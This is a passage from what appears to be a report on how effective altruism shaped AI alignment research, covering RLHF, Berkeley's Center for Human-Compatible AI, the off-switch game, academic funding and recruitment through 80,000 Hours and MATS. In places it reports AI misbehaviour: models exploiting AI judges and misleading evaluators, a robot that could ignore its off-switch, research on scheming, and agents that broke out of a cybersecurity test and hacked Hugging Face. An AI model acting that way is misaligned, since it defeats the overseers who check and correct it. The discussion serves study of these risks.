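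Verifiable rewards became central in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek used them to train its reasoning model R1. *PaperGym* (2026) calls them the dominant approach to training models to reason. In 2026 some developers train several specialist models, then combine their skills in one general model.

A program can check a sum or test a piece of code, but it can't tell whether a condolence letter is kind. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes reward models based on preferences as suited to almost any task but sometimes hard to understand, and verifiable rewards as reliable but limited to answers that a program can check. Some developers now have an AI judge mark answers against a list of criteria. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this approach depends heavily on the quality of the judge. A model can learn to exploit the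 judge's mistakes.

Lambert notes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that reasoning models still go through large amounts of RLHF. Josh McGrath, who works on post-training at OpenAI, told Latent Space, in *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, that RLHF and training with verifiable rewards belong to the same family of methods and differ in their data.

### How much effective altruists contributed

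*In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, puts "Developed RLHF" first on a list of the movement's achievements in AI. Alexander counted anything effective altruists had funded or done themselves, and he admitted to mixing them somewhat with rationalists and other people worried about AI. His evidence was that at least two of the 2017 paper's six authors, including Christiano, called themselves effective altruists. He also wrote that the first people to give feedback were volunteers whom Christiano found among rationalists and effective altruists.

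The claim that volunteers gave feedback is hard to reconcile with the paper, which says the feedback came from contractors and the researchers themselves and thanks four contractors by name. Volunteers may have helped with an earlier trial, but five hours of work cost $36, so OpenAI could easily have managed without them.

Alexander also attributed the paper to OpenAI's safety team, although half the paper's authors worked at DeepMind. The authors' links to effective altruism vary. Christiano's are the strongest, since he also advised Open Philanthropy and was a research associate at Bostrom's institute. Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy too, but Alexander couldn't tell whether he was an effective altruist. Leike had worked at Bostrom's institute, and Shane Legg had worried about AI since before the movement existed.

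The movement's money is harder to trace. Christiano's grant from the Future of Life Institute supported his work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but most of the grant programme's money came from Elon Musk. The paper also thanks Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead, Daniel Dewey and Toby Ord for helpful discussions, along with many researchers from Google and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was for general support, so nobody can say how much of it paid for RLHF. Google paid for DeepMind's part of the work, and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI well before InstructGPT.

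By 2022 the work involved many more people. InstructGPT had 20 authors, including Christiano, Leike and Long Ouyang, who had also received a Future of Life Institute grant. John Schulman, listed first in ChatGPT's acknowledgements, had led the development of the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train it. He had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so he doesn't clearly belong to either group.

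Effective altruism's best claim to credit for RLHF therefore rests mainly on Christiano, who pursued the idea for alignment reasons when most of his colleagues thought it was impractical.

### How much sooner it came

In the comments on his 2023 essay, Christiano wrote that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later", and that Schulman would have developed it or something equally good. He thinks his team did the work before it mattered commercially, and that other people would have done it once it did.

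He gave no estimate of the delay, but a year or two seems plausible. Companies had a strong commercial reason to refine language models only after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. By then OpenAI had a working version of RLHF, which had taken about two years to build. A team starting from nothing in 2020 could have worked faster than that by learning from the academic work, but it would probably have reached InstructGPT's results later than OpenAI did.

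Christiano thinks the earlier start was good because RLHF was meant to be a first step. He expected it to fail once AI systems did work that people couldn't judge, and he wanted to try fixes such as debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge. Researchers could hardly test these fixes until the basic method worked. RLHF also gave them realistic failures to study, such as models that mislead their evaluators.

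The criticism he found most compelling was that many of these follow-up methods didn't work well on the models of the time. He had expected debate and similar techniques to become interesting with models about a hundredth the size they turned out to need. Alignment researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent those years on problems that smaller models could help with. The criticism weakens his case considerably, because an early start is worth less if researchers must wait for bigger models before taking the next step.

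### The objection that it sped up AI

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the same discussion that RLHF had done serious damage. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He added that no other company focused on making AI more capable had built its own RLHF system, except Anthropic, which many of the same people had started.

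Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He compared two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002, which had learned by imitating good answers, and text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF. The difference between them seemed real but modest. He believed a chatbot trained only on good conversations would have had much the same effect.

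The comparison is suggestive, but the two models may have differed in other ways, including their training data. Habryka also thought RLHF was better at stopping a chatbot from saying things that would embarrass its maker. His example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which insulted and threatened users in early 2023. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he was relying on another writer's guess. A commenter replied that Sydney was badly trained even for a model without RLHF.

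Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the numbers than their argument suggested. Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano readily accepted. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks.

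These are guesses, and measuring the effect in weeks leaves out part of Habryka's worry, that large, less careful companies would join the race and resist regulation. But if Christiano is right that imitation would have worked nearly as well as RLHF, then RLHF could have arrived a year or two early and brought powerful AI forward by only days or weeks.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because other people would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by advancing AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or in a different way, can matter a great deal even if it would have happened eventually, and that if the work did speed up AI, that harm still has to be weighed against the benefits. His logic was right, but the benefits are harder to estimate than the harm, because they depend on whether later alignment methods succeed.

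### What the method's success says about priorities

Nearly every leading AI company has used RLHF, but this is weak evidence that they made alignment a priority. The method improved their products with very little sacrifice, so its adoption doesn't show what companies would do if alignment required a large one. Ouyang and colleagues observed that companies already tuned the models they deployed on human data, usually to improve performance on a specific task rather than to advance alignment. They also warned that companies might not adopt an alignment technique that made models much worse at other things. InstructGPT lost some performance on standard tests, but the researchers recovered most of it by mixing ordinary text back into the training.

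If alignment means making AI do what its users intend, then a company that trains a chatbot to follow instructions is working on alignment, even if it only wants to sell subscriptions. That argument is fair for everyday failures, such as ignoring a request or inventing a quotation. But Christiano himself rejected the assumption that any progress on RLHF is progress on alignment, and argued that researchers should have to show that their work addresses an important failure.

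The work before 2020 is better evidence of effective altruism's influence. OpenAI and DeepMind paid safety researchers to develop RLHF when they were using it to train simulated robots and neither company had a chatbot to sell. Later, commercial pressure was enough to sustain the work on RLHF. Customers complain when a chatbot ignores their instructions, but they may not notice when an answer only looks right, as with the robot hand in front of the camera. Christiano had wanted to move on to that problem once the basic method worked.

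## UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the spread of alignment in universities

In 2016, Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy gave it about $5.6 million. Few academics worked on alignment then, and many academics thought it slightly disreputable. By late 2025, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, was calling AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, Transformer reported.

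### How Russell came to the problem

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell traces his interest in controlling AI to David Lodge's campus novel *Small World*. In the novel, a young scholar asks a panel of famous literary theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and the question confuses them. Russell thought someone should ask the leaders of AI what would happen if they succeeded. He and Peter Norvig ended the 1995 first edition of their textbook with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which reached no firm conclusion.

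Russell did not get the question from Eliezer Yudkowsky, since the Singularity Institute did not exist until 2000. Outsiders may have had more influence on his answer. He writes that by 2010 many people had begun to think superhuman AI might be bad, though few of them were mainstream AI researchers. The textbook's third edition, from around that time, discussed Yudkowsky's idea of Friendly AI. By 2013 Russell had decided that the issue was possibly the most important question facing humanity.

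That November, he tried out the argument on an audience of mostly retired people at an art gallery in south London. He told them that if aliens wrote to say they would arrive in 30 to 50 years, there would be pandemonium, yet hardly anyone was preparing for superintelligent AI. The following April, he publicly committed himself to this view in an article with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists.

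Effective altruists approached Stuart Russell after he had made up his mind. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he told its staff that some of his colleagues regarded long-term AI risk as a fringe subject for people without technical credentials, while others took it as an attack on their field. Russell thought the biggest obstacle was the lack of a technical framework, which left researchers who took the problem seriously with no obvious way to begin. He suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two. He thought government science agencies might start funding the work after a few years of papers, and considered earlier government funding conceivable but unlikely.

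### The 2016 grant

Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years for the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Its staff had not come across another mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks as Russell. They also believed that successful attempts to build a new research field often involved funding academic centres. A centre at a major university would make alignment look like a normal part of computer science, and students could learn about it without leaving their departments. Seven other professors from Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan joined Russell.

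According to the grant page, Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce a centre without substantial new funding. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military's research agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, but he had committed most of this money or soon would. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF) for $7 million to $10 million, but those grants were very competitive and the decision was months away. Open Philanthropy knew of no other donor likely to give a large sum soon.

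The Center for Human-Compatible AI probably would not have opened in 2016 without money from effective altruists, though it might have opened later. A conventional charity, the Leverhulme Trust, had already funded related work on a large scale, giving the University of Cambridge £10 million in December 2015 for a centre on the future of AI. But the Cambridge centre covered ethics, policy and philosophy as well as technical questions, and Russell wanted to train computer scientists.

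Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of its technical advisers.

It gave another $200,000 in 2019, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019), and $11,955,246 over five years in 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). Together with the earlier grant, these come to $17.7 million.

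Open Philanthropy also supported the centre through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that helps university researchers with things such as hiring. It gave the charity $403,890 for its work with the centre (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*, 2017). Later grants included $250,000 to provide the centre with engineers, $705,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for continued support, and $500,000 for interns. These grants bring the total to almost $20 million.

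Taillandier and colleagues give a much larger figure, $211 million between 2016 and 2023. That would average more than $25 million a year, whereas Russell hoped the centre's budget would eventually reach about $7 million. The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point.

### Why a robot might let people switch it off

Russell had the centre's best-known idea on the Paris Metro in 2014. *AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine article based partly on an interview with him, explains that designers had assumed a machine should pursue a fixed, known objective. Russell thought it should instead try to give people what they want while remaining uncertain what that is.

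Nick Bostrom had argued that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people switching it off. In the 2016 paper *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell showed how uncertainty can remove that reason.

Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a pile of old newspapers. It estimates an even chance that its owner would gain 10 points from the extra space or lose 6 because she was saving them. Acting immediately has an expected result of 2 points (half of 10 minus half of 6), and switching itself off has a result of 0. The robot can also announce its plan and wait. If the owner wants the papers, she will switch it off, and the result is 0. If she doesn't, she will let it continue and gain 10. Waiting therefore has an expected result of 5 points, so the robot does best by letting her decide whether to switch it off.

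The general rule is:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

U is the value of the action to the owner, and E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. The left side is what the robot expects if the owner decides, and the right side is the best it can do alone. They are equal only if the robot knows that the action won't hurt her, or that it won't help her. Otherwise, it gains by letting her choose.

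The result assumes that the owner knows what is good for her. If she often presses the switch by mistake, the robot has less reason to defer to her. In 2017, Ryan Carey pointed out that if programmers give the robot a wrong model of what people might want, it can become confident in a mistaken conclusion and ignore the switch. Russell answers that the machine should never become certain, but nobody has shown how to guarantee this in a large neural network.

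AI companies have not adopted the idea in this form. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also involves learning what people prefer, but it usually trains the main model to maximise a fixed score, the kind of objective Russell warned about. The centre has influenced companies and other universities more through its students. Besides Rohin Shah at Google DeepMind, they include Hadfield-Menell, who became a professor at MIT, and Adam Gleave, who founded the safety research group FAR.AI.

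### The Oxford institute that closed

Oxford had a research centre on these questions 11 years before Berkeley did. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023). Effective altruism did not get its name until six years later. A small part of James Martin's gift of more than £70 million to Oxford, then the largest in the university's history, paid for the institute. *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, repeats a story told at the institute that the university liked to seat donors next to exciting academics at dinner, and that Bostrom won Martin over by talking about existential risk.

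Effective altruists later supported Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Open Philanthropy committed more than £13 million to it in 2018. But the institute belonged to the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its farewell statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds".

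Oxford's researchers supplied many of the field's early concepts, but Campos and Schiff note in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that only a minority of them had a background in technical AI research. Their institute also depended on a faculty that could close it even though donors were willing to fund it. At Berkeley, Russell's students earned ordinary doctorates and published at ordinary AI conferences, so their department could recognise their work as computer science without believing in superintelligence.

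### Fellowships, professors and the National Science Foundation

Open Philanthropy also funded students at other universities. In 2018 it committed about $1.1 million to the first seven recipients of its fellowship for doctoral students in AI. It wanted excellent machine learning researchers who were interested in AI's risks, and not all of the recipients made careers in alignment. Aditi Raghunathan became a professor at Carnegie Mellon and studies how to make models reliable. Noam Brown, who had helped build a program that beat professional poker players, went on to develop reasoning models at OpenAI.

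Grants to professors were often larger. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million to researchers in Montreal led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Bengio has since become one of the best-known scientists to warn about AI, but he dates his alarm to 2023, after ChatGPT, so the grant didn't cause it. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave MIT $1.43 million for research by Aleksander Madry on how tiny changes to an image can fool AI models. Madry later ran OpenAI's preparedness team.

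Open Philanthropy also funded smaller projects. It recommended $140,050 for work with David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal. In April 2025 it gave Stanford $743,500 for interpretability research led by Christopher Potts, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research*. That February it had invited academics and others to submit proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research.

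Many of these professors already worked on related problems, so the grants often expanded existing research, but they may still have changed what students worked on. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said that grants would probably draw academics to safety research, though their proposals might be hard to judge. He did not particularly sympathize with the movement's fears and saw no evidence that machines were likely to improve themselves in a runaway chain reaction. But he told GiveWell that funding agencies were less interested in safety than in making AI more capable, and he wanted the NSF to start funding safety research.

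In 2023, the National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme offered $20 million for research on machine learning systems that stay safe in unfamiliar conditions. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures provided half of the money, and the first awards that autumn totalled $10.9 million.

Russell had predicted something like this nine years earlier, with a framework coming first, then papers, then government money. The NSF might well have waited longer if donors had not paid half. But this doesn't show that effective altruists persuaded the agency to care about safety, because it often shares the cost of programmes and in 2019 had set up one of the same size with Amazon, on fairness in AI.

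### What AI researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's forecasting project, has asked people who publish at the leading AI conferences whether society should prioritize AI safety research more than it does now. It also showed some of them Russell's argument that a very capable machine with a slightly wrong objective could do great harm, and asked how important this problem was.

| Survey | Conferences | Replies | Response rate | Want more priority for safety research | Call Russell's problem very important or one of the field's most important |
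|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 48% | 39% |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 69% | 58% |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% | 54% |

Nearly all the change came between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT can't have caused the rise, because the 2022 survey ended in August, three months before OpenAI released it. Possible causes include earlier AI progress, such as GPT-3 in 2020, as well as Russell's influence, the 2015 open letter and years of grants. The surveys can't show how much each contributed.

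The survey figures have several weaknesses. More than four-fifths of the people AI Impacts contacted in the two later surveys did not reply, and those who cared about the subject may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts also has close ties to effective altruism. The surveys defined safety research to include work on making AI easier to understand and policy research on spreading its benefits, so a respondent could want more safety research without worrying about superintelligence.

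Concern about catastrophic risks from AI has spread much further among researchers than the theory that Yudkowsky and Bostrom developed. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a paper published in 2025. He found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a central step in Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014).

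### How many papers there are

Researchers' publications have changed less than their opinions. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated in 2024 that researchers had published about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022. The annual number roughly quadrupled over that period, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research. (The observatory belongs to the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy helped to set up.)

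Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 1,278 papers on "responsible AI" at leading conferences in 2024, up 29% from 992 the year before. The count includes work on privacy and fairness, so it overstates the growth of alignment research.

AI as a whole has also grown much larger. Russell's Berkeley AI course had 25 students in 1990 and more than 900 by 2019. Safety research would have attracted many more people than before even if it had grown only as fast as the rest of the field.

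Any count of AI safety research at universities depends on whether it includes people who work on the same problems for other reasons. A hospital that uses AI to read X-rays needs to know when an image is unlike anything in the software's training data, and an alignment researcher might want the same warning from a more dangerous system. If such work counts, academics have done a great deal of safety research without help from effective altruism. The field is much smaller, and owes much more to the movement, if it includes only papers about systems that might escape human control. Research done for other reasons may also neglect the hardest parts of the problem, since someone working on X-rays has no reason to study a model that deliberately hides its mistakes.

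### Academics who kept their distance

For years, working on alignment was risky for academics. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that a better person might spend more time on AI safety, but "if I did, I would stop getting funding". The professor also could not have supported as many students. Grants like Open Philanthropy's made funding less of an obstacle.

A graduate student in one study had rejected effective altruists' case for AI safety because it seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how much the lives of future people matter. The movement's moral argument persuaded him more than its technical one, which helps explain why computer scientists who didn't share the philosophy stayed away from AI safety.

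Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Some scholars still reject the subject. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat warnings that AI will wipe out humanity as another form of hype that makes the companies' products sound more powerful than they are.

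### Did the money draw attention from present harms?

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until she lost her job there in 2020. In a 2022 essay for *Wired*, she argued that effective altruism was promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety. She wrote that wealthy donors were paying for students, conferences and research centres devoted to hypothetical superintelligent machines, while companies exploited low-paid workers to label data and used AI in ways that hurt people who had little power to object. She added that the same donors had helped fund the companies racing to build the machines they feared.

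Some evidence suggests that funding influences what academics study. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described why researchers who study language had taken up mechanistic interpretability, a subject popular with safety funders: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A professor who takes on an interpretability student has less time to advise one who wants to study discrimination.

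The best reply is that money not spent on alignment would probably have gone to Open Philanthropy's other priorities, which included pandemics and farm animals, rather than to fairness research. Research on present harms also had other backers. Gebru's institute opened in 2021 with $3.7 million from funders including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, and the NSF started its programme on fairness four years before its programme on safety. Campos and Schiff write that the AI ethics movement has had unusual success with governments, whose AI strategies nearly always discuss ethics at length.

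A 2025 experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether attention to existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. They showed news about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about it but did not make them less concerned about bias or misinformation. The study measured public opinion, however, and its findings may not apply to professors, who have limited time and doctoral places. Gebru is probably right that donors changed what some computer scientists study, but it is much less clear that they reduced the total amount of work on present harms.

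Russell also separates the two subjects less sharply than she does in her essay. He became a prominent campaigner for a ban on autonomous weapons after Human Rights Watch emailed him in 2013, according to Henshall's profile in TIME. He also uses social media as an example of misalignment that causes harm without superintelligence. An algorithm that tries to maximise clicks can learn to change what users think, because some people are easier to predict than others.

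### A field that talks to itself

Another complaint is that safety researchers cut themselves off from the rest of science. They often publish on LessWrong instead of in journals, get their money from the same few donors, and live and socialise together. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine learning conferences, they said that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Academics who study language have complained that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. Transformer made this case at length.

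Researchers defend these habits mainly as a way to save time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, said that even fast conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time given how fast AI moves. Peer review in computer science has also deteriorated, and some overworked reviewers have chatbots do their reviews. The field was also so small for years that its researchers naturally got to know one another.

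Speed justifies posting results early, but not ignoring people who have already solved the problem. The Berkeley centre is a better answer to the charge, because its students had to satisfy reviewers who had no obligation to effective altruism. But the centre still relied heavily on one donor, which was a weakness. Governments have begun to offer alternative funding. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, open to academics.

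Christopher Summerfield and colleagues made the most specific version of the complaint in 2025, about research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when scientists hoping for a result read too much into anecdotes. They took the risk seriously and asked for better experiments with proper controls. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face. The incident made it hard to dismiss serious misbehaviour as something worried researchers had imagined, but explaining why the agents did it still requires the careful experiments Summerfield's group asked for.

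## 80,000 Hours, student groups and MATS: how people were recruited

Effective altruists gave career advice, supported student groups, and paid for programmes that trained interested graduates as alignment researchers, rather than leaving recruitment to professors.

Much of the money came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. One of its teams tries to get more people working to prevent global catastrophes, these days mostly from AI. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* by Asya Bergal (2026), who is a member. She argues that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety can nearly double their lifetime impact. This isn't true if the friend would have chosen that career anyway.

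Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, went through nearly every stage of the route. At 14 he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's fan fiction, which led him to LessWrong and effective altruism. At Cambridge he made friends in the student effective altruism group but still expected to go into finance. In his second year he had a call with 80,000 Hours, which told him he was being too perfectionist about AI safety careers and put him in touch with people who worked in the field. After graduating, he nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street. Instead he spent a year on internships at Bostrom's institute, DeepMind and Stuart Russell's centre, and then Anthropic offered him a job.

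### Career advice

80,000 Hours gives free career advice and is named after the length of a typical career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). By December 2023 its staff had held one-to-one calls with more than 4,800 people, and its newsletter had over 350,000 subscribers, according to *80,000 Hours spin out announcement and fundraising* (Bowerman, 2023). In the first ten months of 2023, visitors to its job board clicked through to AI safety and policy vacancies about 190,000 times. Some people had found jobs at DeepMind and OpenAI this way.

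Open Philanthropy paid for 80% of 80,000 Hours' general budget. 80,000 Hours asked other donors for the remaining 20%, or $1.2 million for nine months, which implies a general budget of roughly $6 million for that period. Open Philanthropy paid for marketing separately. One Open Philanthropy grant from this period was worth £4.4 million.

80,000 Hours also counts "plan changes", because clicks and subscriber numbers are weak evidence of its effect on careers. Plan changes are major decisions, such as taking a job or starting a doctorate, that people say they might not have made without its help. It had recorded 604 by the end of 2022 and guessed that the true number was closer to 2,000. But the count covers every cause 80,000 Hours recommends, including pandemics and nuclear war, and it can include decisions that people would have made anyway.

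Some potential donors were unconvinced. One pointed out that staff had grown by about 35% in 2023, while only one of the main measures, clicks on job adverts, had risen much. Bowerman replied that some of the new staff worked on internal systems and that the team had focused more on the quality of calls than the number. 80,000 Hours also estimates that people usually change their plans one to four years after the period when they use its services most, so the effect of hiring new staff would take a while to appear.

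### Student groups and reading courses

Gabriel Wu received a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk, when he started at Harvard. He joined a group of seven to ten students who met each week in a dining hall to discuss the subject. He later attended a bootcamp on interpretability, interned at the safety group Redwood Research and led the Harvard AI Safety Team, which had grown out of such meetings. He now works on alignment at OpenAI. He gives much of the credit to older students who kept reminding him to apply for things.

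The Harvard group also ran a reading group based on AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Students elsewhere can take online courses from BlueDot Impact, which Coefficient Giving funds. Kairos gives campus groups money and advice. Campus groups can bring many more students into the field, but they easily collapse without good organisers, as 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* warns.

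Retreats and workshops introduce students to possible employers. Adam Kaufman, another member of the Harvard group, met Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, at a student retreat. Kaufman thinks their conversation in a hot tub probably got him his job at Redwood. Such meetings help young people with no contacts in the field, but they favour those who live near the right university.

### MATS

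People don't learn to do alignment research just by reading about it, and in the early 2020s few universities had a professor who could supervise them. Stanford students started MATS to provide that supervision and ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22. MATS pairs each newcomer with an experienced researcher for about three months. Mentors have come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and many small research groups.

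Fellows in the summer 2026 programme worked for 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or remotely. MATS gave each fellow $15,000 to live on and $12,000 for computing, along with housing and meals. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process. For 120 fellows, the stipends and computing would cost about $3.2 million, not counting housing or staff. That autumn, MATS moved to three programmes a year.

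MATS's donors have included Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn gives money. In a 2024 MATS survey of people from its first four programmes, 30% said they would have taken part with no stipend, instead of the $4,800 a month MATS was paying.

Of the 72 alumni who answered that survey, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or in AI control, which tries to keep AI systems safe even if they are misaligned. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, which is often precarious. One wrote that they had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. Only 46% of alumni answered, and people with good news are more likely to do so. But even if nobody who ignored the survey worked on alignment, about 36% of all alumni would be working in these areas.

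More recent figures are higher. MATS says 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. It is harder to say how long people stay. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, does not establish how many still work on AI safety one, two or three years later.

MATS seems to have made the most difference when alumni founded organisations. Marius Hobbhahn had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015 and was already doing safety research on a personal grant when he joined MATS in early 2023. He decided there that deceptive AI systems were the biggest problem and that nobody was testing for them. He found his first colleagues in the programme and started Apollo Research, which he says "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

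Other alumni described smaller effects. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said one of their publications possibly or probably would not have happened without the programme. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, which does not require peer review. One respondent thought they might have improved more as an engineer if they had stayed in their old machine learning job.

MATS accepts about one applicant in 18, so its fellows were likely to do well anyway. A fairer test of its effect would compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If most of those applicants also found alignment jobs within a year or two, MATS would have sped up careers and perhaps improved research, but done much less to enlarge the field.

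### What people say brought them in

In 2020, Open Philanthropy tried to measure the influence of these programmes. It sent a long questionnaire to 242 people who worked, or might work, on what it considered the most important longtermist problems. They included people interested in AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. Open Philanthropy offered each of them $200, and 217 replied.

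Open Philanthropy began its questionnaire by asking people what had happened since they became teenagers that increased their "expected positive impact on the world", compared with people of similar ability and background. It told them not to limit themselves to effective altruism. Respondents then picked the four factors that mattered most. Between 45% and 50% of their answers clearly involved effective altruism or related ideas, such as rationalism. Other answers included general altruism and "my mom".

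Next, respondents rated 34 organisations, authors and discussion groups by how much each had helped or hindered them. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, lists seven that did well under several methods of scoring:

- 80,000 Hours
- the Centre for Effective Altruism
- local and university effective altruism groups
- the Future of Humanity Institute
- Bostrom's writing
- Yudkowsky's writing
- Peter Singer's writing

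Even in a survey run by effective altruism's largest AI funder, respondents gave a good deal of credit to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Bostrom's institute, whose work on AI risk began before the movement did.

Student groups received 65% to 75% of the credit given to all effective altruism groups. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40% to 55%. This may partly reflect whom Open Philanthropy knew, since it reports that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities.

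Half of those who gave their age had first come across the ideas by age 20. About 36% of first encounters involved a friend, relative or other personal contact. Open Philanthropy found that no single person had introduced more than two respondents, so the movement does not seem to have relied on a few prolific recruiters. School and university classes introduced some people, but all except one of those classes were in philosophy, and computer science departments did very little of the recruiting.

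A second survey in 2023 got answers from 329 people, including employees of AI companies. Without being given a list to choose from, 60% of respondents named something Bergal's team was funding as one of the four biggest influences on their careers.

| Influence | Share who put it in their top four |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
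| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| LessWrong | 4% |
| MATS | 2% |

MATS scored low partly because it was new. Bergal says the answers mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022.

### How far to trust the answers

The biggest problem with the 2020 survey is how Open Philanthropy chose whom to invite. It asked its advisers, some of whom worked at organisations on the list of 34, to recommend promising people they knew. It also looked for people who already knew the movement's ideas well, or were close enough to someone in the community that the questions wouldn't seem strange. A machine learning researcher who took up alignment after reading a conference paper and had never met an effective altruist would probably not have been invited.

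The survey therefore can't show what share of alignment researchers came through effective altruism. At most, it shows which parts of the movement mattered to people already close to it. The 2023 survey has a similar weakness, because Open Philanthropy found some respondents through the programmes it wanted to assess.

People's answers also depended on how staff asked the question. Open Philanthropy came first or second when its name was on the list respondents were given, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences themselves. Respondents knew who was running the survey, and their answers were not anonymous to the funder, so some may have wanted to be polite to an organisation that might fund them.

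Staff also weighted each person by how valuable they expected that person's career to be. OpenAI scored much better with the weights than without them, because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that OpenAI had helped them. The weighted scores combine respondents' experiences with the funder's opinion of which jobs matter.

Both surveys also covered only people who stayed in the field, so someone who found a student group cultish and left to work on databases would appear in neither. Rose acknowledges that the 2020 data is mostly about success stories.

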